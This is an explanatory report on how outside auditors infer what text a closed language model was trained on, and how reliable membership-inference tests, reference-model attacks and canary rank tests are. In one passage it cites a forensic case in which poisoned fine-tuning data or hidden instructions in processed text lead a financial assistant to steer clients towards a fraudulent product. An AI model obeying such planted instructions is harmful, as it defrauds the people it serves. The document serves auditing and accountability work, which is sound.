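# What outside auditors can infer about a closed model's training data and its behaviour

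## What an outside auditor can see and needs to show

A closed model is an AI model that outsiders can query but whose weights and training data the developer keeps private. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed. The weights are the numbers, often many billions, that turn an input into an output, and the training data are the texts the developer used to compute those numbers. An outside auditor is anyone other than the developer who examines a closed model, such as a researcher, a regulator, a hired audit firm, or a publisher that suspects its books were used in training.

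Auditors have several reasons to ask about training data. A copyright or privacy dispute may depend on whether a particular text was in the data. Exam questions in the data can make a model's exam results worthless. When a model gives false or harmful answers, the data are an obvious place to look for the cause. Developers publish a little about their data, some of it because the EU AI Act requires them to, and auditors have to infer the rest from how the model behaves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside review of the leading AI companies, defines an audit as work based on "deep, secure access to non-public information", which few of the people who now study closed models have.

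### How a language model is made

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train such a model. They first collect text, largely from the internet, and remove duplicates and unwanted material. In pretraining, they then run the model over billions or trillions of examples, while an algorithm keeps adjusting the model's weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

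The quantity that this procedure drives down is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. At a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If that probability was one half, the loss is 0.69; if it was one in a hundred, 4.61. For a text of *n* tokens, one takes the average:

loss = −(1/*n*) × the sum, over all tokens, of log *p*(token | the tokens before it)

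Training lowers a model's loss on the texts it was trained on, so a low loss on a text is evidence that the text was in the training data. This evidence is weak because any competent model has a low loss on legal boilerplate and plain, predictable prose, whether or not it was trained on that particular text.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet work well as an assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into one by training it on examples of good answers, then rewarding it for outputs that human raters prefer or that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. The model can pick up habits at this stage that did not come from any web page.

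The public uses the model as part of a larger system. The developer, or another company that rents the model, adds a system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's words) and often filters that block or replace certain inputs and outputs. Bengio and colleagues note that ChatGPT combines several models of different sizes with web access and content processing. Someone who types a question into ChatGPT is therefore testing the whole system.

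### A wrong dose in one language

An invented case shows how many places a failure can come from. A health service offers patients a chatbot that runs on a closed model. In 2022 regulators halved the maximum daily dose of a common drug. Patients who ask in English, German or Italian get the new figure. Patients who ask in Slovene get the old one, in fluent prose and without a warning. At least five explanations fit:

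- Most Slovene web pages about the drug date from before 2022, so the pretraining data contained the old figure far more often than the new one.
- The data did include recent pages, but in bad machine translation, and a sentence that warned against the old dose came out in Slovene as a recommendation.
- The people who rated Slovene answers in post-training worked from an old reference book, and the reward went to answers with the old dose.
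- The health service's system prompt contains a dosing table for Slovene-speaking patients, and nobody has updated it.
- The model produces the old dose in every language. A filter swaps in the current one everywhere except in Slovene, for which nobody built a filter.

If the missing filter is to blame, the auditor needs to explain instead why the results are right in the other languages.

Models tend to do worse in languages with little text online, and on the cultures that go with them. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. Someone who knows the field will therefore probably suspect the old web pages. That is a reasonable starting guess, but the general pattern would be the same if the dosing table were the cause.

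### Levels of access

Which of the five explanations an auditor can check depends on what the auditor can get at.

| What the auditor has | What it allows | Who usually has it for a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Send prompts, collect answers | Any user, including most researchers |
| Log-probabilities | Compute the loss, at least in part | Customers, where the interface returns them; some evaluators by agreement |
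| Fine-tuning interface | Train the model further on one's own examples, on the developer's servers | Some customers, where the developer offers it; some evaluators by agreement |
| Weights | Run, inspect and alter the model itself | The developer |
| Weights with training data | Search and count the texts as well | The developer |

Everything in the table is publicly available for a few models. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a model released with its data and intermediate versions, and names Apertus and Marin as similar examples. Researchers test their methods on such models because they can check their results against the right answer. A method that works on these models may not work on a closed one.

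The literature mostly describes access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but papers define these terms differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts log-probabilities and fine-tuning as grey-box access and treats information about the training data separately, so an evaluator could have white-box access and know almost nothing about the data. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025), white-box access includes the whole training set. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), an investigator with grey-box access has the logs, the system prompt and any database that the system consults, but not the weights.

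The health service is in this position, which does not fit on the ladder in the table. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a similar case, in which a financial firm's AI assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause might be poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted database entry, hidden instructions in text the assistant processed, a model update or a weak check on transactions. The firm can replay the parts it controls, and the company that made the model can examine the fine-tuning data. A regulator who sees only the outputs has to reason from probes and substitute models, and can be much less confident in the conclusion. Likewise, in the Slovene case, the health service can read its own system prompt in five minutes, while a researcher with text-only access may never see it.

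*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives a fairly hopeful account of access in practice, in which internal teams have white-box access, trusted third parties have grey-box access, regulators have one or the other, and researchers and users have black-box access. Charnock and colleagues reviewed published evaluation reports and found that even evaluators whom companies invite to test for dangerous capabilities often get only black-box access and little time. Two such teams had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. One was Apollo Research, which describes access before release as something several companies have granted voluntarily (Apollo Research, 2026). Developers have a reason to limit access, since, as Charnock and colleagues point out, a customer can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design.

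Access also shrinks over time. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues could still cite GPT-5 as their example of a model that users can fine-tune. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. The same page says that OpenAI will remove the original August 2025 version of GPT-5 from the interface on 11 December 2026. An auditor still trying to explain one of that version's failures would then be unable to run further tests on it.

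Text-only access is still useful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides concrete evidence about the system being audited, whereas a document might describe a different version.

### Presence, composition and cause

An auditor of the Slovene chatbot might want to make any of three claims. A claim of presence is that a certain leaflet with the old dose was in the training data. A claim of composition is that most of the Slovene medical text in the data dates from before 2022. A claim of cause is that the chatbot would not give the old dose without this text. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others, though people move from one to the next in conversation.

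Wu and Cao remark that somebody who holds the training set has no need to infer membership. An outsider has to argue from the model's behaviour, such as a low loss on the leaflet, and needs a baseline to judge whether that loss is low. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that the baseline must be the same model trained without the leaflet. They imagine a developer who has collected the text and then flips a coin to decide whether to drop it before training. But if twenty pharmacy sites copied the leaflet, a model trained without the original would still have trained on its wording, and the auditor has to decide whether that counts as training on the leaflet.

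A claim about composition, such as what share of the training data is old medical text, also depends on everything else in the data. Confirming that one leaflet was included reveals almost nothing about that share. The same is true of a thousand leaflets, unless the auditor knows how they were picked and how many others the test missed.

The traces of presence and composition also overlap. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last stage of training before post-training, which covers 50 billion tokens, for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They kept the data and their order the same, except that they replaced some of the original text with one document from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, chosen by coin flip. They then compared the new model with the institute's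 original model, which had trained without these documents. Including a scientific paper lowered its loss by 0.023 per token relative to its excluded partner. But the excluded papers also had a loss 0.042 per token lower than under the original model, because the new model had trained on more papers like them. Most of the total drop in loss for included papers therefore came from composition, so an auditor could not treat the whole drop as evidence of presence.

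Even the full dataset does not settle a claim that the old pages caused the model's answer. Such a claim is about what a second model, trained the same way but without those pages, would tell a patient who asks in Slovene. When an auditor argues only that the pages were in the training data, the model without them is just a point of comparison, and checking the developer's files could replace it. To test a claim of cause, even an engineer with every training text on disk would have to train the second model. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so nobody is going to do that over one wrong dose. Banaei and colleagues could compare two real models because theirs was small and the institute had already published one of the pair, but an outsider to a closed model has no second model to compare it with.

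The claim that the old Slovene pages caused the answer is also incomplete unless the auditor specifies what would have replaced them. If nothing replaced them, the model might carry over the English figure or make one up. If current pages replaced them, it would probably give the new dose. The claim could be true relative to one of these alternatives and false relative to the other. Causes can also be redundant. If the old pages and the raters' rewards would each have been enough to produce the old dose, removing either alone changes nothing, and an auditor who removes them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

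Some possible causes are easier to test. If the health service suspects its dosing table, it can delete the table and ask the model again. Testing is harder for causes from earlier stages of training, and hardest for the pretraining data.

### How often a test is wrong

Most tests of presence compute a score and compare it with a threshold. The simplest test, which *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses as its starting point, uses the model's loss on a text as the score. If the loss is low enough, the test labels the text a member, meaning that it was in the training data. The true positive rate is the share of members that the test labels as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it labels as members.

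In an example with invented losses, five member texts have losses of 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.5 and 2.9, and five non-member texts have losses of 1.8, 2.4, 2.7, 3.0 and 3.2.

| Declare a member if the loss is below | Members caught | True positive rate | Non-members wrongly declared | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.70 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 2.35 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 2.60 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 2 of 5 | 40% |
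| 2.95 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 3 of 5 | 60% |

A looser threshold identifies more members but also wrongly flags more non-members. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under it, the AUC, summarises the test in one number. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen member has a lower loss than a randomly chosen non-member. In this example, the member has the lower loss in 17 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.68. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1.

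Despite its score of 0.68, the test identifies no members when the threshold is strict enough to avoid every false accusation, because a non-member has the lowest loss of all ten. Carlini and colleagues found the same problem with a real image classifier. On an even mix of members and non-members, the loss test was right 60% of the time, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% it identified none of the members. They recommend that researchers report how many members a test identifies at a very low false positive rate, because averages don't show it.

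In the OLMo experiment, Banaei and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.767 with the twin for comparison, but at a false positive rate of 1% the test caught only 3.8% of members. A refined score and a separate threshold for each type of source raised that to 31.4%. Suppose a publisher ran the plainer version on 10,000 articles, 100 of which were in the training data. The test would correctly flag about 4 and wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900, so about 96% of accusations based on those flags would be false.

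And this publisher at least knows that the false positive rate is 1%. Zhang and colleagues define the rate for a given text *x* as a probability over models that did not train on it:

false positive rate = Pr(the test declares *x* a member, given that training left *x* out)

Measuring the test's error rate directly would require training such models and counting how often the test is wrong. An outsider can't do this for a closed model because they have neither the data nor the training procedure.

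## Membership inference: was this text in the training data?

Testing whether a text was in a model's training data is usually called membership inference. The basic test compares the model's loss on the text with a threshold. Most tests first correct the loss for how predictable the text would be if the model hadn't trained on it. Researchers call these tests attacks because they first studied them as a way to expose private data.

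### Ways to score a text

The plain loss skips the correction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model behind the Slovene chatbot has a loss of 0.9 on the warning that closes every medicine leaflet and a loss of 2.3 on one leaflet's dosing paragraph. By plain loss the warning looks much more like training data, although any model that had read a few leaflets would predict it well. Now the auditor brings in a reference model from another developer, which has losses of 1.0 and 2.7 on the same two passages, and computes

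reference score = reference model's loss − audited model's loss

The warning scores 0.1 and the dosing paragraph 0.4, so the paragraph now stands out.

This comparison works only if the reference model resembles the audited model in everything except the text at issue. If the reference model's developer collected less Slovene, its model will do worse on all Slovene medical writing, and a gap of 0.4 will appear even for leaflets that neither developer had. The score would then reflect the composition of the training data rather than membership, the same confusion that Banaei and colleagues measured in OLMo 2.

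Other scores don't need a second model. The Zlib score divides the loss by the size of the text after ordinary file compression, to adjust for repetitive text, which should be easy for any model to predict. The Min-K% score, as *Excess Separability* (2026) defines it, is the mean log-probability of the k% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few words that the model rates as very unlikely, and that training on the text would have raised their probability. Suppose two ten-token sentences both have an average loss of 1.0. In the first, every token has a loss of 1.0, while in the second, eight tokens have a loss of 0.5 and two have a loss of 3.0. With k at 20, the score covers only the two least likely tokens, whose average loss is 1.0 in the first sentence and 3.0 in the second, so the test rates the first as more likely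 to have been in the training data.

To compute a score called ReCaLL, the auditor places several texts known not to be in the training data before the text being tested, then measures how much worse the model predicts that text. The score is based on the assumption that the added texts worsen predictions more for texts the model trained on.

To compute any of these scores exactly, the auditor needs the model's log-probabilities for words the auditor supplies, but most closed models' interfaces do not return them.

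### The likelihood-ratio attack

LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack that Carlini and colleagues proposed, replaces the single reference model with many. The auditor trains reference models on random subsets of data like the developer's, so that some of them train on the text *x* (the IN models) and the others do not (the OUT models). Each model's loss on *x* goes into one of two groups, and the auditor fits a probability curve to each group. If *s* is the audited model's loss on *x*, the score is

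Λ(*x*) = *p*_IN(*s*) / *p*_OUT(*s*)

The likelihood ratio Λ(*x*) is how much more likely the observed loss on a text *x* would be if the model had trained on *x* than if it had not. The auditor declares *x* a member of the training data when Λ(*x*) reaches a threshold, which is usually set so that only a chosen share of known non-members would reach it.

To continue the invented case, suppose the IN models' losses on the dosing paragraph centre on 2.30 and the OUT models' on 2.36, both in bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the audited model's loss is 2.31, Λ is about 1.6. This is weak evidence of membership, raising an auditor's estimate from 50% to only 62%. A loss of 2.20 would give a Λ of about 23.

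The OUT models provide a baseline that an outsider to a closed model lacks, which is the loss this text would have if the developer had left it out. Training them requires the developer's procedure, similar data and a lot of computing power, so LiRA is mainly useful as a benchmark. If it does badly even when researchers have these resources, simpler scores are unlikely to do well for auditors who have almost none of them.

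### LiRA on language models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, ran LiRA at a larger scale than anyone had before. They used OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 design to train more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on text from C4, a public collection of web pages. For each experiment, they drew a fixed pool of texts and trained every reference model on a random half of it. Members and non-members therefore came from the same source and period, and differed only by chance.

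The first experiments tested how many reference models the attack needs. On a model of 140 million parameters, going from 1 to 8 IN models raised the AUC by 13.3% in relative terms, going from 8 to 64 raised it by 7.6%, and doubling from 128 to 256 raised it by 0.2%. More computing power would therefore not have made the attack much stronger, and most of the later experiments used 64 IN and 64 OUT models.

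They then attacked models trained in a fairly ordinary way, with 20 tokens per parameter and a single pass over the data.

| Parameters of the attacked model | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA beat random guessing at every model size, but its AUC never reached 0.7. Even among the 1,000 texts with the highest scores against the 140-million-parameter model, 287 were not in the training data.

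Repeating the training data made the attack stronger, but mostly at loose thresholds. For a model of 44 million parameters, one pass over the whole dataset gave an AUC of 0.620. When Hayes and colleagues instead trained the same design twice on half of the data, keeping the total amount of text the same, the AUC rose to 0.744. For a model of 140 million parameters, ten passes over the data raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. At very low false positive rates, however, the attack caught fewer members after the second pass than after the first. This matters to auditors because they need a strict threshold before accusing somebody.

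An AUC averages over many texts, while a rights holder usually cares about one. To see how steady the verdict on a single text is, Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of a model of 302 million parameters on exactly the same texts, changing only the random seed that set the order of the data. They attacked all the copies with one set of reference models and counted how often each text came out as a member. The flip rate of a text is the chance that two randomly chosen copies give opposite verdicts:

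flip(*x*) = Pr(the verdict on *x* from one copy differs from the verdict from another)

The measure of disagreement is 0 when all copies agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. Hayes and colleagues called a text a coin flip if a standard statistical test could not distinguish the copies' verdicts from fair coin flips. With 127 copies, this means that between 52 and 75 of them classified the text as a member of the training data.

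The attack's average success hardly changed between copies of the model, with an AUC of 0.752 ± 0.007. Yet at a false positive rate of 2%, the attack's decisions were coin flips for 18.4% of the members, and 39.8% had a flip rate of at least 0.4. Even at a false positive rate of 0.1%, 15.4% of the correct identifications of members were coin flips that depended on the order in which the model read its data. An auditor has only one copy of the model and can't tell which decisions are coin flips.

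These copies were trained on about 500,000 texts, roughly a thirtieth of what Hayes and colleagues considered the right amount for a model of that size. The smaller dataset made the attack more successful overall than in ordinary training. The percentages therefore come from an unusual setting, although the cause, overlapping IN and OUT curves, is not specific to it.

### Why earlier tests seemed to work

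Simpler tests, which use no reference models, had appeared to do better than this. Hayes and colleagues put their AUCs at around 0.8 in several earlier papers. Most of these papers used dates to pick texts that a model had certainly seen and texts that it had certainly not seen. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, takes its members from Wikipedia text from before 2017 and its non-members from after 2023. A model whose training data end in 2020 will predict a passage about the events of 2023 poorly because the passage contains names and facts that are not in those data. It would predict a 2016 passage better whether or not it had trained on that passage.

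In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) ran a control experiment on Min-K%, a membership test. They compared older Wikipedia passages that the developers of the Pythia models had held out of training with passages from after 2023. Neither group was in the training data, so a working membership test should have found no difference. Min-K% separated the groups anyway, which means it was detecting when the passages were written.

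In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed that blind baselines did better than the published attacks on the attacks' own benchmarks. A blind baseline is a classifier that guesses membership from the text alone, without querying the model. It might count words and learn that passages mentioning 2023 are non-members. If an attack cannot beat a blind baseline, its score is no evidence about what the model trained on.

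Publishers can easily mistake the effect of an article's age for evidence that a model trained on it. A newspaper that wants to know whether a model trained on its 2019 articles might compare them with its 2026 articles, which the model cannot have seen. The model will probably have a lower loss on the older articles, but this might well be true even if the developer had never scraped the newspaper's website.

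*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to remove the date gap between members and non-members. It tested the simpler scores on models of up to 12 billion parameters trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, and took non-members from the part of the Pile that the developers had held out. In most settings the scores barely beat guessing. Duan and colleagues attributed this to training on very large datasets for only a few passes, and to an unclear boundary between members and non-members. Hayes and colleagues have since shown that a stronger attack finds a signal under such conditions, though a small one.

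### Larger models and carefully matched texts

A billion parameters is small for a current model, and the results from Hayes and colleagues show no clear trend to extrapolate to larger ones. When they trained models on 20 tokens per parameter, attack success did not consistently rise or fall with size. When they trained every size on the same 8.3 million texts, larger models were easier to attack. Developers of leading models increase both size and data, and repeat some sources more than others, so results from small models do not settle how well the attacks would work on leading ones.

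In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested simpler attacks on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, whose training data anybody can search. They matched members and non-members by wording and, where the information existed, by date and quality. They also rejected any non-member if 20% or more of its 13-word sequences appeared in the training data. A word-counting classifier without access to the model then scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on every type of text, so it could do no better than chance at telling members from non-members.

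Of 15 attacks that need no labelled examples, Zlib, one of the oldest, did best, with an average AUC of 0.68. The average across all 15 was 0.58. Three attacks that learn from labelled examples did no better than Zlib, and the strongest of them fell from 0.68 to 0.61 when its examples came from other types of text. The average for the 15 attacks rose with model size, from 0.56 at 1 billion parameters to 0.60 at 13 billion, but only to 0.61 at 32 billion.

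The type of text mattered far more than the size of the model. Among the attacks that worked at all, the average AUC was 0.62 on general web pages, 0.50 on scientific papers and 0.88 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems used to test models. On GSM8K, the Zlib attack came close to a perfect score with the largest model. Repetition does not seem to explain the difference, because the web pages appeared in the training data about nine times each and the maths problems about six. The mathematical content does not explain it either, since the AUC was only 0.57 on maths pages from the web. If the interface returns log-probabilities, an auditor who suspects training on test questions like these therefore has better prospects than a publisher with a news archive.

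Shi and colleagues also built a version of the benchmark without the careful matching. On maths web pages, the AUC of the plain loss rose by 0.29 and the AUC of Zlib fell by 0.31. Poor matching can therefore hide a real signal or create a false one, and an auditor cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

In closed models too, a text seen once among billions probably leaves a faint trace, which repetition or an unusual format can strengthen. The specific limit of 0.7 does not carry over. Zlib already passed it with the largest OLMo 2 model, averaging 0.72, although the maths problems raised that average considerably. On pretraining data alone, Zlib reached 0.61.

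### Testing with text-only access

An auditor with text-only access can only estimate a model's loss on a text, by sampling the model's answers. Two methods from 2026 do this. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) introduced one of them, SimMIA, which goes through a text word by word. The auditor gives the model the first word and asks for the next one many times, then does the same with the first two words, and so on. At each step, the share of answers that match the real next word estimates that word's probability.

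On commercial models Yi and Li could afford only ten samples per word. A word with a true probability of 3% will then fail to appear about three times out of four, and the estimate will be zero. SimMIA therefore gives partial credit for answers close in meaning to the real word, measuring closeness with a separate language model. It then borrows the idea of ReCaLL and repeats the whole procedure with known non-members *P* in front of the text:

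SimMIA(*x*) = −(1/*L*) × the sum, over the *L* words, of *s*(word | *P* and the words before it) / *s*(word | the words before it)

Here *s* is the word's score. If the non-member text placed in front makes the model worse at guessing the words, the ratios fall and the total rises, which counts as evidence of membership.

WPMIA, from Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, turns the word estimates into logarithms and averages them over the text before it compares anything, because ratios for single words become unstable when a probability is near zero. It also uses known members as a second kind of prefix. If LL is the estimated average log-probability of the text, the score is

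*S*(*x*) = (LL after non-members − LL after members) / LL with nothing in front

Both papers tested closed models on WikiMIA-25, a benchmark that Yi and Li built. The tests used 120 member texts and 120 non-member texts of 32 words each, excluding the few that served as prefixes.

| Method and who ran it | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimMIA, Yi and Li | 0.867 | 0.754 | 0.757 |
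| SimMIA, exact matches only, Yi and Li | 0.808 | 0.774 | 0.902 |
| SimMIA, Niu and colleagues | 0.605 | 0.741 | 0.833 |
| SimMIA, exact matches only, Niu and colleagues | 0.657 | 0.757 | 0.906 |
| WPMIA, Niu and colleagues | 0.663 | 0.782 | 0.910 |

The AUC of 0.91 may reflect differences in date rather than membership, because the members in WikiMIA-25 describe events of 2015 and 2016, and the non-members describe events from March to September 2025. This gap of more than eight years is wider than the one that made WikiMIA unreliable, and neither paper's comparison includes a blind baseline. Detecting membership this well from text alone would be remarkable, given that LiRA could not reach an AUC of 0.7 with 128 reference models. The member labels are also assumptions, since nobody outside the companies has checked that these passages were in the training data, although the assumption is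 reasonable for old Wikipedia text.

The prefixes may make this problem worse. Putting several passages from 2025 before another passage from 2025 indicates the period, which alone may improve the model's guesses. The same prefixes wouldn't help with a passage from 2015, so the score would separate the two periods even if the model had trained on neither. The results for ReCaLL, which also uses prefixes, are consistent with this. Yi and Li report an AUC of 0.961 for it on WikiMIA-25 with a Pythia model, but an average of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, on the matched texts in OLMo-Detect. On the school maths problems it fell to about 0.10, because the problems in the prefix served as worked examples and improved the model's predictions on the texts where the method relies on them getting worse.

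Both papers also use MIMIR, a benchmark that Duan and colleagues built from the Pile and that does not divide its texts by date. On MIMIR, SimMIA's AUC averaged about 0.70 for Pythia models, a little below that of the plain loss. On general web pages, its AUC was between 0.52 and 0.57, which better indicates what a text-only auditor should expect for an ordinary document.

The gap between the two runs of SimMIA on Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.867 against 0.605, is another reason for caution. Ten samples per word leave a lot of noise. In a test on Pythia, Niu and colleagues found that WPMIA's AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.68 when they took 10 samples instead of 100. Even with ten samples per word, running the small benchmark took about 240,000 requests per model and cost $267 for GPT-5 Chat, or a little over a dollar for each 32-word passage. At that rate, testing a single novel would cost thousands of dollars.

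WPMIA also needs texts that the auditor already knows were or were not in the training data. When Niu and colleagues mislabelled 6 of its 14 prefix texts, its AUC dropped to 0.49. For outside auditors, they suggest using public documents from before the model's cutoff date as likely members and newer ones as non-members, but this builds a date gap into the test. They also tried synthetic prefixes and got an AUC of 0.75, but again on WikiMIA. They tested the method only on English, which would be a further problem for an auditor of the Slovene chatbot.

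Better access to the model helps more than a better scoring method. When Yi and Li used the log-probabilities that GPT-4.1 mini returns for the words it generates, SimMIA's AUC rose from 0.853 to 0.937. This comparison also uses WikiMIA-25, so the absolute AUCs are unreliable, but both were measured on the same texts.

### Near-copies and paraphrases

All these tests assume that a text is either in the training data or out of it. But a non-member may share most of its sentences with a member, as with the leaflet that pharmacy sites copied, and a test may then flag it as a member. When Shi and colleagues looked for non-members among arXiv papers, no candidate passed their overlap filter, so they had to leave arXiv out.

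The opposite error is also possible. Duan and colleagues found that small changes in wording strongly affect the scores, so a lightly edited copy of a member can come out as a non-member. This matters if a developer has another model rewrite documents before training on them. The rewritten leaflet could still teach the model the old dose, even though the original's exact wording never entered the training data. A test on the original could then correctly come back negative for that wording, but a publisher would be wrong to conclude that the developer had not used its work. The result would also mislead someone trying to explain the wrong dose if it led them to rule out the leaflet as a possible cause.

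### From a flag to an accusation

In the earlier case of a publisher with 10,000 articles, most flags were false largely because only 1% of the articles were in the training data. Suppose instead that the publisher tests 1,000 articles, 100 of which were in the training data, using a test with a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 5 |
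| Non-members | 900 | 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 14 |

Only 5 of the 14 flagged articles, or 36%, were in the data, although the test is five times as likely to flag a member as a non-member. In general, if a share *m* of the texts are members,

share of flags that are right = *m* × TPR / (*m* × TPR + (1 − *m*) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Had half of the articles been members, the same test would have flagged 25 members and 5 non-members, and 83% of its flags would have been right. Most benchmarks use an even split like this, so their results look better than the same test would in a search through a large archive with few members.

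Text-only methods would also produce many false flags in the publisher's archive, even if their reported figures are accurate. At a false positive rate of 5%, WPMIA identified 22.1% of members with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 67.3% with GPT-5 Chat. At those rates, about 33% of its flags in the archive would be correct for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for GPT-5 Chat.

The publisher does not know *m*, which is part of what it wants to find out. It also cannot measure the false positive rate on a closed model, so it would have to use a rate from experiments on other models.

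## Tests whose false positive rate is known

A publisher cannot use a false positive rate measured on other models to prove anything about a closed one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no membership inference attack, however good, can serve as proof against a commercial model as long as outsiders have no second model trained without the disputed text. Their main remedy is to put something random into the text before publication, so that the false positive rate follows from the random draw and not from the model.

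### Why other texts make a poor comparison

The usual substitute is to run the test on texts that the model certainly did not train on and count the false alarms. This count measures how often the test wrongly flags other texts for one particular model, but the publisher needs to know how often the test would flag its article across models trained without it. In an extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, models that have not seen a text *x* have a loss of 0 on it half the time, depending on randomness in training, and always have a loss of 1 on every other unseen text. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 will wrongly flag *x* half the time but never flag the other unseen texts, so the publisher would estimate the false positive rate as zero.

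The other texts must also resemble the article, and texts from after the model's cutoff date usually don't. Some researchers therefore compare papers from the month before the cutoff with papers from the month after. Zhang and colleagues object that this covers only the last month of data, and that the developer may have collected that source a year earlier. In that case, none of the tested papers was in the training data, even if the model trained on thousands of older ones.

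Unpublished drafts are a flawed comparison for a published text, although they cover the same subject in the same style and no crawler can have found them. A finished article is usually more polished than its drafts, which may lower its loss even if the model never trained on it. A bigger problem is that publishing a text changes what other texts say. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list on which "Leo Osborne" was just as likely as "Harry Potter", and that a developer then removes every passage of the books from its training data. The model will still predict the published version better than one about Leo Osborne, because it has trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. A fair comparison would require changing the name everywhere on the web and training the model again.

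### Ranking a random string

A better comparison uses a string that the publisher draws at random and that nobody has a reason to quote. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article. The publisher can hide the number in the page's code, where a crawler will collect it but readers won't see it. Researchers call a planted string a canary.

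To test a model, the publisher computes the loss on the real number and on the other numbers it could have drawn, then ranks them from the lowest loss to the highest. If *X* is the set of possible strings and |*X*| is how many there are, then for a model that did not train on the planted string

Pr(the planted string ranks in the top *k*) ≤ *k* / |*X*|

The proof starts with a fixed model. At most *k* strings can rank in its top *k*, and the publisher was equally likely to draw each of the |*X*| strings, so the chance that it drew one of those *k* is at most *k*/|*X*|. This holds for every model the developer might have trained without the string, so it also holds on average over them.

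The publisher therefore does not need the missing second model. The audited model may well favour some numbers, such as 123456789, but the publisher was no more likely to draw those than any others. The publisher can also avoid ranking all billion possibilities by drawing 999 alternatives at random and ranking the real number among the resulting 1,000. The probability that the real number ranks first by chance is then at most 1 in 1,000.

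Several weak results can add up to a strong one. Suppose a publisher drew a separate number for each of 20 articles, and 10 of the 20 rank in the top tenth of their lists. Chance alone would put about two there. The probability of at least 10 is

the sum, for *j* from 10 to 20, of C(20, *j*) × 0.1^*j* × 0.9^(20 − *j*) ≈ 0.000007

where C(20, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* articles out of 20. Chance would produce such a result about 7 times in a million. The calculation is valid only because the publisher drew the numbers separately. If all 20 articles carried the same number, there would be one draw and one rank, and a place in the top tenth would have a chance of one in ten. The publisher must also choose the articles and the cut-off before looking at the ranks, and be able to show a court that it drew the numbers before publication.

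The bound assumes independence, meaning that the choice of string has no effect on the training data beyond the string's own presence. A hidden random number probably meets this condition, but a hero's name does not.

Ranking by loss requires log-probabilities, which auditors of closed models usually lack. However, the proof doesn't use the loss, so any score that treats all the candidates alike will work. An auditor with text-only access could shuffle the real number in with nine others and ask the model which one belongs to the article. A model that had not trained on the number would pick it at most one time in ten. However, the model might do no better even if it had trained on the number.

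### How often a string has to appear

The bound limits false accusations but doesn't ensure that the test will detect anything. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) examines what detection requires. In its method, a rights holder draws a secret random seed, which determines either a string to append to every document or a pattern of letters to replace with lookalikes from other alphabets. The test compares the model's loss on the real version with its loss on versions made from other seeds. The share of those versions with a lower loss is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model had not trained on the watermark. This is the same rank test, so the bound on false accusations still holds.

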